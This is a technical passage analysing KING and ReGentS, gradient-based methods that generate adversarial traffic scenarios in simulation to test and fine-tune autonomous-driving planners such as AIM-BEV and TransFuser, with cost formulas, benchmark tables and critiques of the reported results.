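$$C_{\text{col}} = \min_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T} d_t(0,i).$$

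KING averages each adversarial agent's distance to the ego vehicle over the rollout and keeps the smallest average. Hanselmann and colleagues chose the minimum to keep several cars from leaving their routes at once and converging on the ego vehicle.

Averaging over time makes every timestep contribute to the gradient, including those long before the near miss. In the hand-computed example, replacing the exact minimum over time with this average makes the first acceleration 5.2 times as influential as the third, up from 3 times. As described earlier, the average can also favour a car that stays near the ego vehicle over one that hits it. *ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) later traced some of KING's failures on recorded traffic to both the average and the minimum.

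The second term keeps adversarial agents from hitting each other:

$$C_{\text{other}} = -\min\left(\min_{i \neq j,\; t} d_t(i,j),\; 1.25\text{ m}\right).$$

While all adversarial agents are more than 1.25 metres apart, this term is constant, so its gradient is zero. Once two of them come closer than that, its gradient pushes them apart strongly. With four agents, its weight $\lambda$ is 3, so one extra centimetre between the two agents when they are closest lowers the total cost by 0.03. Moving an agent one centimetre closer to the ego vehicle at a single timestep lowers the cost by only 0.01/80, which is 240 times less.

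The third term penalizes driving near or beyond the edge of the road. Let $M$ be a map that is 1 wherever cars may not drive and 0 elsewhere. Convolving it with a Gaussian $G$ blurs the hard edge into a slope, and the cost adds up the blurred values at the four corners $c_{t,k}^{\,i}$ of each adversarial agent's box:

$$C_{\text{road}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{4} (G * M)(c_{t,k}^{\,i}).$$

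The Gaussian has a variance of 1 when distances are in metres. If it integrates to one and the road edge is straight, a corner on the edge adds 0.5, a corner half a metre inside the road adds 0.31, and a corner two metres inside adds 0.02. A car in the middle of a wide road therefore incurs almost no penalty, while a car drifting outwards gets a usable gradient before it crosses the edge. The blurred map is flat again several metres off the road, but this doesn't matter because the rollout has ended by then.

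Hanselmann and colleagues set the weights separately for each number of agents. The off-road weight $\gamma$ is 20 for one or four agents and 23 for two. The repulsion weight $\lambda$ is 5 for two agents and 3 for four, and is unnecessary for one.

In some of KING's scenarios, cars that never meet the ego vehicle drift into the oncoming lane or change lanes for no visible reason, even though the collision cost selects only one agent. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to the lack of rules within the drivable area. The Adam optimizer may also contribute, because the off-road term gives every agent at least a small gradient and Adam scales small gradients up to steps of ordinary size.

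### Making the indirect path usable

To compute the full gradient, Hanselmann and colleagues needed a planner that was differentiable from input to output, so they trained a neural network, AIM-BEV, to imitate the rule-based expert. Its input is a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down image of the road, the lanes and the other vehicles. The image has 192 × 192 pixels at 5 pixels per metre, so it covers 38.4 × 38.4 metres. AIM-BEV predicts four future positions for the ego vehicle, and two controllers convert them into steering and throttle.

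A differentiable renderer draws the BEV image, so the image can be differentiated with respect to the positions of the other cars. Hanselmann and colleagues replaced the hard clips and thresholds in the controllers with smooth curves tuned to behave like the originals.

The bicycle model's rule against rolling backwards, which sets any negative speed to zero, needed a similar repair, because it cuts the gradient along the indirect path whenever the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill. The smooth replacement is a softplus function,

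$$\text{softplus}(v) = \frac{1}{7} \ln\left(1 + e^{7v}\right).$$

A speed of 1 m/s stays almost unchanged, but a speed of zero becomes 0.1 m/s, so a stopped car creeps forward. In return, some of the gradient gets through at negative computed speeds, where the hard rule blocks it entirely. Half gets through at zero and about 3% at −0.5 m/s, so hard braking still weakens the gradient.

Even then, the gradients along the indirect path exploded, which can happen with long products of planner Jacobians. Hanselmann and colleagues clipped the gradient that passes through the BEV image to a norm of 0.05, which preserves its direction. The "full" gradient in their experiment is therefore the direct gradient plus the clipped indirect one.

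### Attacking TransFuser

TransFuser, the second planner in the study, takes a front camera image and a lidar scan. CARLA's graphics engine generates both but provides no derivatives of the pixels or laser points with respect to the positions of the other cars, which rules out the indirect path.

The direct path needs no such derivatives. KING gets the sensor data from CARLA, runs TransFuser on it, and uses the resulting positions of the ego vehicle in the distance cost. Hanselmann and colleagues report that with four adversarial agents, TransFuser collided in at least 80% of the scenarios. On routes through busy junctions with CARLA's hand-written scenarios, it collided in 17.5%.

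KING needs only black-box access to the planner, but it must rerun it after every update to see how the planner responds to the altered traffic. A tester with a new planner has to repeat the whole search.

These reruns take up most of KING's running time. In the experiments with AIM-BEV, one iteration of random search, which needs a rollout but no gradient, took 1.38 seconds on average. One iteration of KING took 1.90 seconds, so roughly three quarters of that time went into simulation.

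The reruns become a serious obstacle when the planner's input takes a lot of compute to produce. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, rendering one photorealistic 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. At that rate, the roughly 95 iterations that KING could complete in its time budget would take about 130 GPU-hours for a single scenario. Dropping the indirect path removes the need to differentiate the renderer, but KING must still run the renderer at every iteration.

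### KING against black-box search

In the main experiment, Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV on 80 routes, 20 from each of four CARLA towns. They searched each route with one, two and four adversarial agents, for a total of 240 searches per method. Each rollout lasted up to 20 seconds of simulated time, and each search had 180 seconds on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU. A search succeeded if it found a collision with the ego vehicle while all adversarial agents stayed on the road and clear of each other. The collision rates don't account for whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash.

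The black-box methods searched over the same controls. Random search tries random changes to the initial controls, while SimBA also builds on the changes that improve the score. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and shifts it towards the best ones. Bandit-TD estimates a gradient from the scores of repeated trials.

| Method | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
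|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING (direct path) | 86.25% | 82.50% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 1.90 |
| Direct and indirect path | 81.25% | 76.25% | 80.00% | 79.17% | 3.26 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50% | 75.00% | 62.50% | 68.33% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.50% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.67% | 1.38 |
| Bayesian optimization | 63.75% | 68.75% | 63.75% | 65.00% | 1.73 |
| SimBA | 60.00% | 71.25% | 61.25% | 64.17% | 1.38 |
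| Bandit-TD | 37.50% | 30.00% | 21.25% | 29.58% | 4.43 |

On the project page, Hanselmann and colleagues advertise a "20% higher success rate" than black-box optimization. That figure is relative, since KING's 82.50% is about 1.2 times the 68.33% of CMA-ES, the best black-box method overall. The absolute difference is 14 percentage points, or 34 of the 240 searches, which is too many to attribute to chance.

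The gain in speed is less consistent. Hanselmann and colleagues measured the GPU time each method needed to find collisions in half of the scenarios. With one agent, random search took 9.25 seconds and KING took 9.98. With two agents, CMA-ES was slightly faster than KING, at 6.73 seconds against 6.96. With four agents, KING was clearly faster, at 6.40 seconds against 9.39 for CMA-ES and 15.22 for random search.

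Even the slower of these times correspond to only about seven iterations for random search with one agent and about six for KING. Half of the initial scenarios were evidently so close to a collision that almost any method could find one. The other half account for most of the difference in collision rates.

A gradient should help more as the number of variables grows. The times fit this expectation, but the collision rates don't. KING's lead over the best black-box method was 19 points with one agent, 8 with two and 10 with four. Black-box search often does best with two agents. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest that a second car makes it more likely that one of them is in a good position to hit the ego vehicle, but that with four it becomes hard to keep them all on the road and apart. Adding cars therefore gives random search more chances of a collision as well as more variables.

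Bandit-TD's poor result shows that KING's gains depend on exact derivatives. Bandit-TD also follows a gradient, but it has to estimate it from several rollouts, so it completed only about 40 iterations in the time available. When Hanselmann and colleagues ran it for longer, it partly caught up with the other black-box methods. KING computes an exact derivative for every control in about half a second more than a plain rollout takes.

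Hanselmann and colleagues also tried a simpler attack that suits these two planners. AIM-BEV and TransFuser base each decision only on the current moment, so a tester can shift one car suddenly and let the scenario continue from there. They found when an adversarial agent came closest to causing a collision, went back one or two seconds, and moved that agent at random by up to 2 metres and 15 degrees. With four agents, the best version found collisions in 61.25% of scenarios. The expert could avoid 53% of these collisions, compared with 76% of KING's. Multiplying the collision rate by the avoidable share shows that about 33% of searches produced a solvable collision with the random shifts and about 60% with KING.

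### Does the full gradient do any better?

Adding the indirect path lowered the overall collision rate from 82.50% to 79.17%. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra computation time. Each iteration with the full gradient took 3.26 seconds, which allowed about 55 iterations in the time that KING needed for 95.

The difference is only 8 searches out of 240, though, and could easily be chance. With four agents the order reverses, with 80.00% for both paths and 78.75% for the direct path alone. That difference is one route out of 80, too small to suggest that the indirect path starts to help in denser traffic.

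Tuning seems to matter about as much as the choice of gradient. In the April 2022 version of the paper, Hanselmann and colleagues reported 75.83% for both paths, and 76.25% with four agents. The final version raised the overall figure by 3.3 points, an increase as large as the remaining gap to KING.

A comparison with equal numbers of iterations is more informative because it excludes the extra computing time of the backward pass. If the indirect path pointed the search in a better direction, including it should improve the results here. Hanselmann and colleagues found similar results with and without it in a longer search. However, they used a preliminary version that performed slightly worse than the final one, and the clipping may have reduced any benefit from the indirect path. With those reservations, the comparison is reasonable evidence that using only the direct gradient loses little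 against AIM-BEV, even when computing time is no concern.

### Cost terms and other optimizers

Hanselmann and colleagues switched off the repulsion and off-road terms in the four-agent setting to see what each cost term contributes.

| Terms in the cost | Collision rate | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 60.00% | 1.59 |
| Collision and repulsion | 66.25% | 1.59 |
| Collision and off-road | 57.50% | 2.03 |
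| All three | 78.75% | 2.03 |

The collision term alone gives a lower rate than random search, which reached 68.75% in the same setting. Following the gradient of the distance is a good way to bring a car close to the ego vehicle, but many rollouts don't count because an adversarial agent has left the road or hit another one first. With four agents, KING's advantage depends on having smooth penalties for these two failures as well as a smooth collision term.

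Neither rule helps much without the other. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the drop to 57.50% to the computing time of the off-road term, but this can't be the main reason, since the complete cost takes just as long per iteration and reaches 78.75%. More likely, enforcing only one rule leads to more violations of the other. Cars that have to stay on the road have less room and run into each other, while cars that only have to avoid each other may drive off the road.

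The choice of optimizer also made a large difference. With four agents, L-BFGS reached only 65.00%, against 78.75% for Adam. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of the cost from recent gradients to choose better steps. It often works well on smooth problems with a few hundred variables, and KING has at most 640. However, each L-BFGS step evaluated the cost up to five times, and every evaluation is a complete rollout with the planner. At 9.31 seconds per step, there was time for about 19 steps. Hanselmann and colleagues also found that L-BFGS tended to get stuck in local optima.

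Newton's method uses the exact second derivatives instead of an estimate. Computing them took 81 seconds per iteration with one agent, 157 with two and 317 with four. With four agents, a single step would have exceeded the entire budget of 180 seconds. The time grows in proportion to the number of controls, at about half a second each, because the software needs additional backward passes to build the matrix of second derivatives.

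### Would a more robust planner change the result?

Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the indirect path will matter more as planners get better at withstanding attacks. The worked example supports this, since the direct search stalled only after the ego vehicle had begun to yield.

AIM-BEV is a mild test in this respect. Its input is a single image, which doesn't show how fast another car is approaching and covers only the area ahead and to the sides. A car behind the ego vehicle has no influence on AIM-BEV, so the direct gradient for that car is exact as long as it stays out of view.

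Later studies tested re-implementations of KING against planners that react more. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, KING caused collisions in 40.85% of scenes when the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path and in 19.14% when a policy trained by reinforcement learning drove it. The drop fits the hypothesis, but the collision rates of other attacks fell even more. The rate for CAT, which picks dangerous trajectories from those a learned traffic model proposes, fell from 94.85% to 30.33%. An ego vehicle that reacts is harder to hit by any method. These tests also built each attack against a recording of the ego vehicle, so KING could not use the repeated closed-loop rollouts it relies on to correct its attack.

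*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) also gives collision rates for unmodified traffic. Against the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules for following the car in front, collisions occurred in 24.49% of scenes with KING and 19.03% with the recorded traffic alone. Against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the rates were 21.26% and 16.80%. KING added only about five percentage points in each case, which is a poor result. The missing indirect path is one possible cause, but neither study tested this by running the search with the full gradient. Another possible cause is the switch from CARLA's orderly traffic to recorded driving.

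Two methods that use the planner's gradient don't settle the matter either, because neither includes a run with the direct path alone for comparison. Yin and colleagues used the exact gradient in the differentiable simulator Waymax, and *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* sends its gradients through a copy of the planner's decision-making layers.

The hypothesis could also be correct but have little practical use. A planner that avoids collisions well often has to choose between going first and giving way, and near such a choice the gradient along the indirect path can explode. AIM-BEV needed gradient clipping even though it often failed to yield. If a planner brakes according to a fixed rule, the derivative of its decision is zero almost everywhere, so the indirect path provides no useful gradient unless someone smooths the rule. A fair test would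 attack the same planner before and after training it to withstand attacks, using each of the two gradients for the same number of iterations.

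## KING's scenarios as training data

Each crash KING finds shows developers a situation that the planner handles badly. To correct the planner, they also need an example of better driving in that situation. Hanselmann and colleagues took such examples from their rule-based expert, trained AIM-BEV on them, and measured whether it then crashed less often.

### The six kinds of collision

With four adversarial agents, KING found no collision in about a fifth of the scenarios, both for AIM-BEV and for TransFuser. In roughly another fifth, it found a collision that the expert couldn't avoid either. Hanselmann and colleagues sorted the remaining scenarios into six groups with k-means, an algorithm that clusters similar data points:

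- cut-ins, and rear-end collisions that the ego vehicle causes
- head-on collisions
- collisions while merging
- side collisions with oncoming traffic
- T-bone collisions in which the ego vehicle drives into the other car's side
- T-bone collisions in which the other car drives into the ego vehicle's side

The first two groups were the most common for both planners, but neither dominated.

Some of these crashes required only a small departure from normal traffic. In one, AIM-BEV took a turn too wide and hit a car that KING had moved slightly off the centre of its lane. CARLA's own traffic keeps close to the lane centres, so a planner that follows its lane badly rarely hits another car. In another crash, TransFuser failed to slow down for a car that had stopped inside a junction. AIM-BEV also merged unsafely in roundabouts, where its forward-facing view is especially limiting.

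The two planners failed in similar ways, and Hanselmann and colleagues conclude that CARLA's ordinary traffic contains too few of these situations to learn from. That is plausible, but the planners are also similar in design. Both imitate an expert and plan by predicting four future positions from a single moment's input.

### The expert as filter and teacher

When the expert tests a scenario, the adversarial agents repeat the motion that KING found. The expert's success therefore proves only that a safe trajectory exists against those fixed adversaries in the simulator.

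The scenarios that the expert failed to solve may still have had a safe trajectory, because the expert's only response to danger is to brake. It may also brake too late, since it considers only cars within 30 metres and, outside junctions, predicts only one second ahead. The 20% of scenarios it couldn't solve is therefore an upper limit on the share that had no safe trajectory.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a single rule-based expert to decide whether a scenario is solvable. Its expert is stronger in one respect, because it is given the other cars' actual future movements. It must also complete a minimum share of its route, so it cannot pass by standing still. The geometric search in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* considers swerving and accelerating as well as braking, and still rejected 15% of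 that method's attacks as unavoidable.

The expert also supplies the training labels. At each moment of a solved scenario, training reduces the distance between the future positions AIM-BEV predicts and those the expert's car later reached. When the expert crashes, there is no safe trajectory to imitate, so the scenario is useless for this kind of training even if a better driver could have escaped.

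A planner trained by reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert's trajectory, but Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable scenarios harm it too. If every action ends in a crash, they all earn the same large penalty, and the planner can't learn which was better. It may become overly cautious instead.

Using this expert as the teacher has two drawbacks. Its demonstrations give the planner many examples of braking for danger but none of swerving around it. Some labels also depend on information that AIM-BEV's single input image lacks. For example, if the expert brakes because a car is approaching fast, AIM-BEV has to learn to brake from an image that doesn't show the car's speed.

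### Fine-tuning AIM-BEV

Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV with four adversarial agents on a large set of junction routes and kept about 300 scenarios that the expert had solved. They held out 20% of these for testing and ensured that no starting position of the ego vehicle appeared in both the training and test sets.

The critical data came to around 8,000 training samples, compared with 91,000 ordinary samples from 12.6 hours of the expert driving in CARLA's regular traffic. For the combined training, Hanselmann and colleagues filled each batch with 40% critical and 60% ordinary samples, so the planner was trained on each critical sample about seven and a half times as often as each ordinary one.

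They tested the fine-tuned planners on the held-out scenarios and on 82 short junction routes in Town10, a CARLA town not used in the attacks or the original training. They filled Town10 with as many cars as the simulator allows, and every route includes a hand-written scenario in which several vehicles enter the junction at once. The driving score in the table is the share of each route completed, multiplied by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

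| Fine-tuning data | Collision rate, held-out KING scenarios | Collision rate, Town10 | Route completion, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.48% | 93.86% | 86.74 |
| Ordinary only | 57.14% | 19.51% | 95.66% | 86.85 |
| Critical only | 28.57% | 6.10% | 91.92% | 88.37 |
| Ordinary and critical | 28.57% | 8.13% | 94.42% | 90.20 |

On Town10, training on the combined data cut the number of routes with a collision from about 14 to about 7. Training on critical data alone cut it to 5, close to the expert's 3, but the gap between 5 and 7 is too small to show that this makes the planner safer than the combined data does. Training on critical data alone also lowered route completion by about two points, while the combined data kept it near its original level and gave the best driving score.

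*RiskStage* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three end-to-end driving models fine-tuned on adversarial scenes. On an open-loop test of such scenes, all three had the fewest collisions after training on adversarial data alone. In closed loop, they scored highest when adversarial data made up 25% or 50% of the training data.

Of the two tests, Town10 is the better evidence that KING's data helped, because nobody had optimized its traffic against AIM-BEV. It is still a narrow test, since both the training scenarios and the Town10 routes concentrate on junctions. On Longest6, a benchmark of long routes that also include rural roads and highways, fine-tuning on the combined data raised the driving score from 35.38 (standard deviation 1.55) to 38.84 (standard deviation 2.96), a gain that could be due to chance. Hanselmann and colleagues point out that Longest6 also tests skills that KING doesn't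 target, such as keeping and changing lanes over long distances.

The Town10 figures come from three evaluations with different evaluation seeds. They show how much a given planner's score varies between tests, but not how much the result would change if the fine-tuning were repeated.

### Why the ordinary-data control matters

Much of the drop from 100% to 28.57% on the held-out scenarios has little to do with critical data, although it looks like the strongest result in the table. The starting figure is 100% by construction, because a scenario entered the set only if AIM-BEV had crashed in it. During the test, the adversarial agents repeat the motion that KING had optimized against the original planner, so any change in driving style can spoil their timing.

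In the near miss computed by hand earlier, the search made the two cars meet at the crossing point at four seconds. If retraining makes the planner drive at 8 m/s instead of 10 and changes nothing else, the ego vehicle is 8 metres short of the crossing point when the other car arrives, and it passes safely behind. A test on the frozen scenario would count this as a collision avoided, although the planner has not learned to yield. Nor is the planner safer in general, because if the other car had never accelerated, it and the slower ego vehicle would both have reached the crossing point at five seconds.

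To measure this problem, Hanselmann and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of AIM-BEV on ordinary data alone, with no critical scenarios. This copy avoided about 43% of the held-out collisions, while its collision rate on Town10, the independent test, rose slightly from 17.48% to 19.51%. So a planner that became no safer on the independent test still achieved about 43 of the 71 percentage points gained with the combined data.

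The remaining difference, from 57.14% to 28.57%, is a fairer estimate of what the critical data contributed. With about 60 held-out scenarios, that is roughly 17 fewer collisions, too many to attribute to chance in the test set. The control doesn't completely remove the problem, because training on critical data may change the planner's general style more than ordinary data does. For example, it may make the planner slower, and a slower planner would also avoid more of the frozen attacks.

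### What a fresh attack would add

A stricter test would run KING again on the fine-tuned planner, with the same initial traffic and computing budget, so that the adversarial agents could adapt to the new driving style. In the example, the search would immediately find a collision with the car that drives at 8 m/s, because the initial traffic already hits it. If the collision rate stayed as high as before, fine-tuning would only have replaced the planner's old weaknesses with new ones.

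The most useful figure would be the share of searches that end in a collision the expert can avoid. For the original AIM-BEV, it was about 60%. A planner that has learned to avoid collisions should rarely crash in these solvable scenarios, though it should still crash in unsolvable ones. The copy trained on ordinary data alone should face the same attack for comparison.

A lower collision rate could mean either that the planner has improved or that the search has become weaker, since KING's direct gradient can stall once the ego vehicle starts to yield. Also running a black-box search, which doesn't depend on that gradient, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

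Hanselmann and colleagues do not report generating new attacks against AIM-BEV after fine-tuning it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test with other attacks in *CAT*. They trained driving policies by reinforcement learning in several ways, then generated new attacks against each finished policy on 100 held-out scenes. A policy trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 43.33% of these scenes, compared with 36.96% for one trained with attacks prepared before training and 28.15% for one trained with attacks regenerated throughout training.

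Adversarial training can therefore reduce collisions even when the attacker adapts to the retrained driver. KING's fine-tuning resembles the weaker version, because KING generated all its scenarios before retraining the planner. But the resemblance is loose, since CAT's prepared attacks targeted the ego vehicle's recorded path, while KING attacked the planner itself. CAT's comparison also can't separate the benefit of updating the attacks from the benefit of aiming them at the driver being trained.

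*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* makes the general case for updating attacks as a planner improves. The planner's remaining failures become rarer and different in kind, so a fixed set of attacks no longer covers them. In tests with several kinds of attack, fine-tuning against an attacker that kept learning lowered the crash rate of PlanTF, a neural trajectory planner, from 35.7% to 26.3%, and that of SMART, another such planner, from 39.6% to 30.5%.

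### Random shifts as a cheaper source of data

The random shifts described earlier, which Hanselmann and colleagues call pose jittering, could also supply training data. After moving one car, they ran the scenario for two more seconds so that the expert could produce the future positions needed as labels.

Larger shifts cause more crashes, but the expert can avoid a smaller share of them. When Hanselmann and colleagues moved a car by up to 1 metre, two seconds before the closest approach, 43.75% of scenarios ended in a collision, and the expert could avoid 66% of these. At up to 2 metres, the collision rate rose to 55.00%, but the avoidable share fell to 48%. Overall, 29% of scenarios yielded usable training data in the first case and 26% in the second. Even the best setting yielded only a little more than half as much usable data as KING.

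An iteration of jittering takes 1.10 seconds, about half as long as one of KING, but this speed doesn't make up for the lower yield when the supply of initial scenarios is limited. Hanselmann and colleagues compared only the amount of usable data and did not fine-tune a planner on the jittered scenarios, so a jittered scenario may be as useful for training a planner as one of KING's.

### Wrong-way driving and needless lane changes

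Hanselmann and colleagues list wrong-way driving and needless lane changes as failures of KING. They suggest that penalizing agents for leaving the centre of their assigned lane could prevent these failures, but warn that tighter rules might make the data less critical and cover fewer unusual situations. They cite the fine-tuning results as evidence that the scenarios are already useful.

Their own examples support the warning. AIM-BEV crashed in the wide turn because a car was slightly off its lane centre, and a strong lane penalty would probably have suppressed that attack. A penalty that applies only when a car crosses into oncoming traffic might keep such cases and remove the worst wrong-way driving, but it would also remove some of the head-on collisions.

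The fine-tuning results are weaker support because they show that the scenarios helped as a whole, but not that the odd ones did no harm. A planner trained on many scenarios in which cars wander across the road may learn to brake when a normal driver would carry on, which could be one reason why fine-tuning on critical data alone lowered route completion. Hanselmann and colleagues could have checked this by fine-tuning a second planner without the odd scenarios, or with scenarios from a search that penalized leaving the lane.

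## ReGentS: why the distance gradient misleads on recorded traffic

KING's traffic in CARLA is simple, with at most four adversarial agents that start out driving in their lanes. When Yin and colleagues ran the same kind of search on recorded city traffic, it often chose a parked car as the attacker, or made a car ahead swerve away from the ego vehicle. They traced these failures to the collision cost and its gradient. ReGentS, their modified search, adds rules to suppress the failures.

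### From CARLA to recorded scenes

Yin and colleagues replaced CARLA with Waymax, a simulator from Fu, Gulino and colleagues' *Waymax* (2023). Its scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains city traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. Each scene lasts nine seconds, with ten timesteps per second. The first second sets up the situation, and Waymax simulates the remaining 80 timesteps. The simulator represents road users as boxes on a map and produces no camera or lidar data.

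Waymax can handle 128 road users per scene, but Yin and colleagues allowed at most 32. The search then has up to about 5,000 controls, compared with 640 in KING's largest setting. Many of the extra cars are parked or waiting.

In Waymax, unlike in CARLA, the search and the final test run in the same differentiable program, so an attack can't fail because of differences between two simulators. Rollouts are also fast on a GPU. Fu and colleagues measured 56 milliseconds for a complete rollout on a V100 when the ego vehicle repeats its recorded driving, compared with about ten seconds on a CPU. A neural planner would add to the rollout time.

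Yin and colleagues trained a version of AIM-BEV on the Waymo data to drive the ego vehicle. They computed the exact gradient of the cost, including the indirect path through the planner that KING leaves out.

### Recovering controls from recorded positions

A recording contains positions, headings and velocities, but the search works by changing accelerations and steering commands. Yin and colleagues recovered these by inverting the bicycle model.

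Waymax's version of the model uses the acceleration $a$ and the path's curvature $\kappa$ as controls. From one timestep to the next, a car with speed $v$ and heading $\theta$ covers the distance $v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2} a\,\Delta t^2$, and its heading changes by $\kappa$ times that distance. Solving for the controls gives

$$a = \frac{v' - v}{\Delta t}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\varphi' - \theta}{v\,\Delta t + \frac{1}{2} a\,\Delta t^2},$$

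where $v'$ is the speed at the next timestep and $\varphi'$ the direction of the velocity there. Fu and colleagues used this direction because it reproduced the recordings better than the recorded heading did. When they replayed Waymo's own car with the recovered controls, it stayed within 4 centimetres of its recorded positions on average.

The formula for curvature divides by the distance covered, so it amplifies noise at low speed. A one-degree error in the direction of travel changes the curvature by 0.017 per metre at 10 m/s, but by 0.35 per metre at 0.5 m/s. The second figure exceeds the limit that Fu and colleagues set for feasible driving, which is 0.3 per metre, or a turning radius of 3.3 metres.

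The recorded quantities also don't always agree with each other. In *Dream to Drive*, Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2025) found that the velocity at the first simulated timestep often doesn't point along the car's heading, although the bicycle model requires it to. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered controls may be noisy and leave the problem to future work. The noise matters for the search because even a small error in a car's heading can change which way the gradient steers it.

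### Which of Waymax's derivatives are useful

Waymax can be differentiated with respect to almost any of its variables, but many of the derivatives are zero. In their 2024 work on driving controllers, Nachkov and colleagues relied on the derivatives of a car's future positions with respect to its controls. An adversarial search needs the same derivatives for the direct path.

The bicycle model doesn't use the road map or the traffic lights, so the derivatives of future positions with respect to them are zero. Waymax doesn't compute impacts, so cars can drive through each other. Its flags for collisions and road departures are either true or false, so they have no useful gradient.

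Yin and colleagues therefore relied on KING's off-road cost to keep adversarial agents on the road. The dataset has no map of the drivable area, so they built one from the recorded road edges.

Nachkov and colleagues also had to fix the bicycle model. It computes speed as $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$, whose derivative is zero divided by zero when the car is stationary. This undefined value can spread through the rest of the gradient, so they added a tiny constant under the square root. They also used a two-argument arctangent instead of a remainder operation to keep angles within one full turn, so that the derivatives are continuous.

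Later work replaced the collision flag. In *Dream to Drive*, Nachkov and colleagues represent each car by a two-dimensional Gaussian and measure how much two cars' Gaussians overlap. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) trains a classifier to approximate the collision and off-road flags. Both methods were designed to help a car avoid collisions.

The Gaussian overlap would be a poor guide for causing collisions. For two cars 4.5 metres long, one behind the other, it is only 0.2% of its maximum when the bumpers touch. With the centres 10 metres apart, it is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of the maximum, so a search that starts from ordinary traffic would have almost no gradient to follow. The distance between the cars' bounding boxes, which KING and ReGentS use, still has a clear gradient at 10 or 50 metres, but that gradient can point in an unhelpful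 direction.

### Fixing on the wrong car

KING's collision cost uses only the smallest average distance, so its gradient reaches one car at a time. Suppose the average distance is 15 metres for a parked car and 20 metres for a car turning through the junction. Only the parked car gets a gradient. Each update brings it closer, so its average distance remains the smallest, and the search may never adjust the turning car's path. Yin and colleagues call this the minimum trap.

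A parked car is also a poor choice of attacker. It can't turn while stationary, so at first only its acceleration has a gradient. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, KING tries to get a stopped car moving even though an oncoming car is better placed to cause a collision.

This problem was less likely in CARLA, where the few cars all had routes that passed near the ego vehicle. In recorded traffic, the car with the smallest average distance to it may be parked at the kerb.

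Averaging over time causes a second problem. A car might come closest to the ego vehicle three seconds into an eight-second rollout and then turn off. To cause a collision, the search should change what the car does in those first three seconds. But an extra 1 m/s at the start moves the car by one metre after one second and by eight metres after eight. Adding up these displacements at whole seconds gives 6 metres up to the closest approach and 30 metres afterwards. Five sixths of the total therefore comes too late to help cause the collision, but the cost function still rewards the car for staying near the ego vehicle during that time.

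In Yin and colleagues' example, a car about to turn right at a junction is pulled back towards the ego vehicle instead. They note that it would be simpler to optimize only the part of its trajectory before the junction.

### Why a car ahead steers away

The steering gradient can be wrong even when the search has chosen a good attacker. Suppose the ego vehicle drives straight along its lane and the adversarial agent is ahead. Let $\alpha$ be the direction from the ego vehicle to the agent. Let $\ell$ and $\varphi$ be the length and direction of the straight line from where the agent received a particular steering command to where it is now. Both angles are measured from the ego vehicle's heading, with left positive.

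Steering slightly further left at that command rotates the agent's later path around the point where it received the command. The agent's current position moves sideways, at right angles to the line it has travelled, by $\ell$ metres per radian. Only the part of this movement that lies along the line between the two cars changes their distance $D$, so

$$\frac{dD}{d\varphi} = \ell \sin(\alpha - \varphi).$$

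This formula uses the distance between centres and leaves out the ego vehicle's reaction. Gradient descent turns the agent left when the expression is negative, which for small angles means $\varphi > \alpha$.

For example, an agent might be 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and 20 centimetres to the left of its line, so that $\alpha$ is about 0.6 degrees. The agent has travelled 10 metres since the command, in a direction 2 degrees to the left. The derivative is negative, so descent steers the agent further left, away from the ego vehicle's line, where it could be hit. The same happens anywhere between the line and 70 centimetres to its left. Beyond that, $\alpha$ exceeds 2 degrees and descent steers the agent right, back towards the line.

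The gradient is correct, because turning left does shorten the distance. A car gains the most distance from the ego vehicle by driving directly away from it, and turning to either side reduces that gain. Steering straight ahead is therefore a local maximum of the cost, and gradient descent turns the car further towards the side to which it already veers.

Each update also makes the next one stronger. If the agent in the example turns 2 degrees further left, the distance shrinks by 1.2 centimetres, but the gradient becomes 1.7 times as large. Yin and colleagues observed the same growth after a single update.

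In perfectly aligned traffic, the steering gradient would be zero. Yin and colleagues point out that recorded cars never line up exactly, even when they drive in the same direction, because the measured headings are noisy. This small heading error can determine which way the car swerves.

Swerving shortens the distance very little. An agent travelling at 10 m/s that braked at 1 m/s² during the same second would shorten it by 50 centimetres. Following the acceleration gradient correctly slows a car that is ahead and speeds up one that is behind. Plain gradient descent would use the brakes much more, but both searches use Adam, so a weak, steady steering gradient produces steps as large as those from a strong braking gradient. Fu and colleagues also limit acceleration to 6 m/s² and curvature to 0.3 per metre, so equal steps use up the steering range twenty times as fast unless the search rescales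 the controls.

In some of Yin and colleagues' examples, the agent ahead swings first one way and then the other. The formula suggests why. Suppose both cars are driving at 10 m/s, and the agent is 20 metres directly ahead, heading slightly left, when it receives a steering command. For the next two seconds, turning further left brings the cars closer. After that, the agent is so far to the side that turning right would bring them closer. Averaged over the rollout, these effects make the search steer the agent right at first, then left in roughly the last three seconds.

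### Why a car behind causes a rear-end collision

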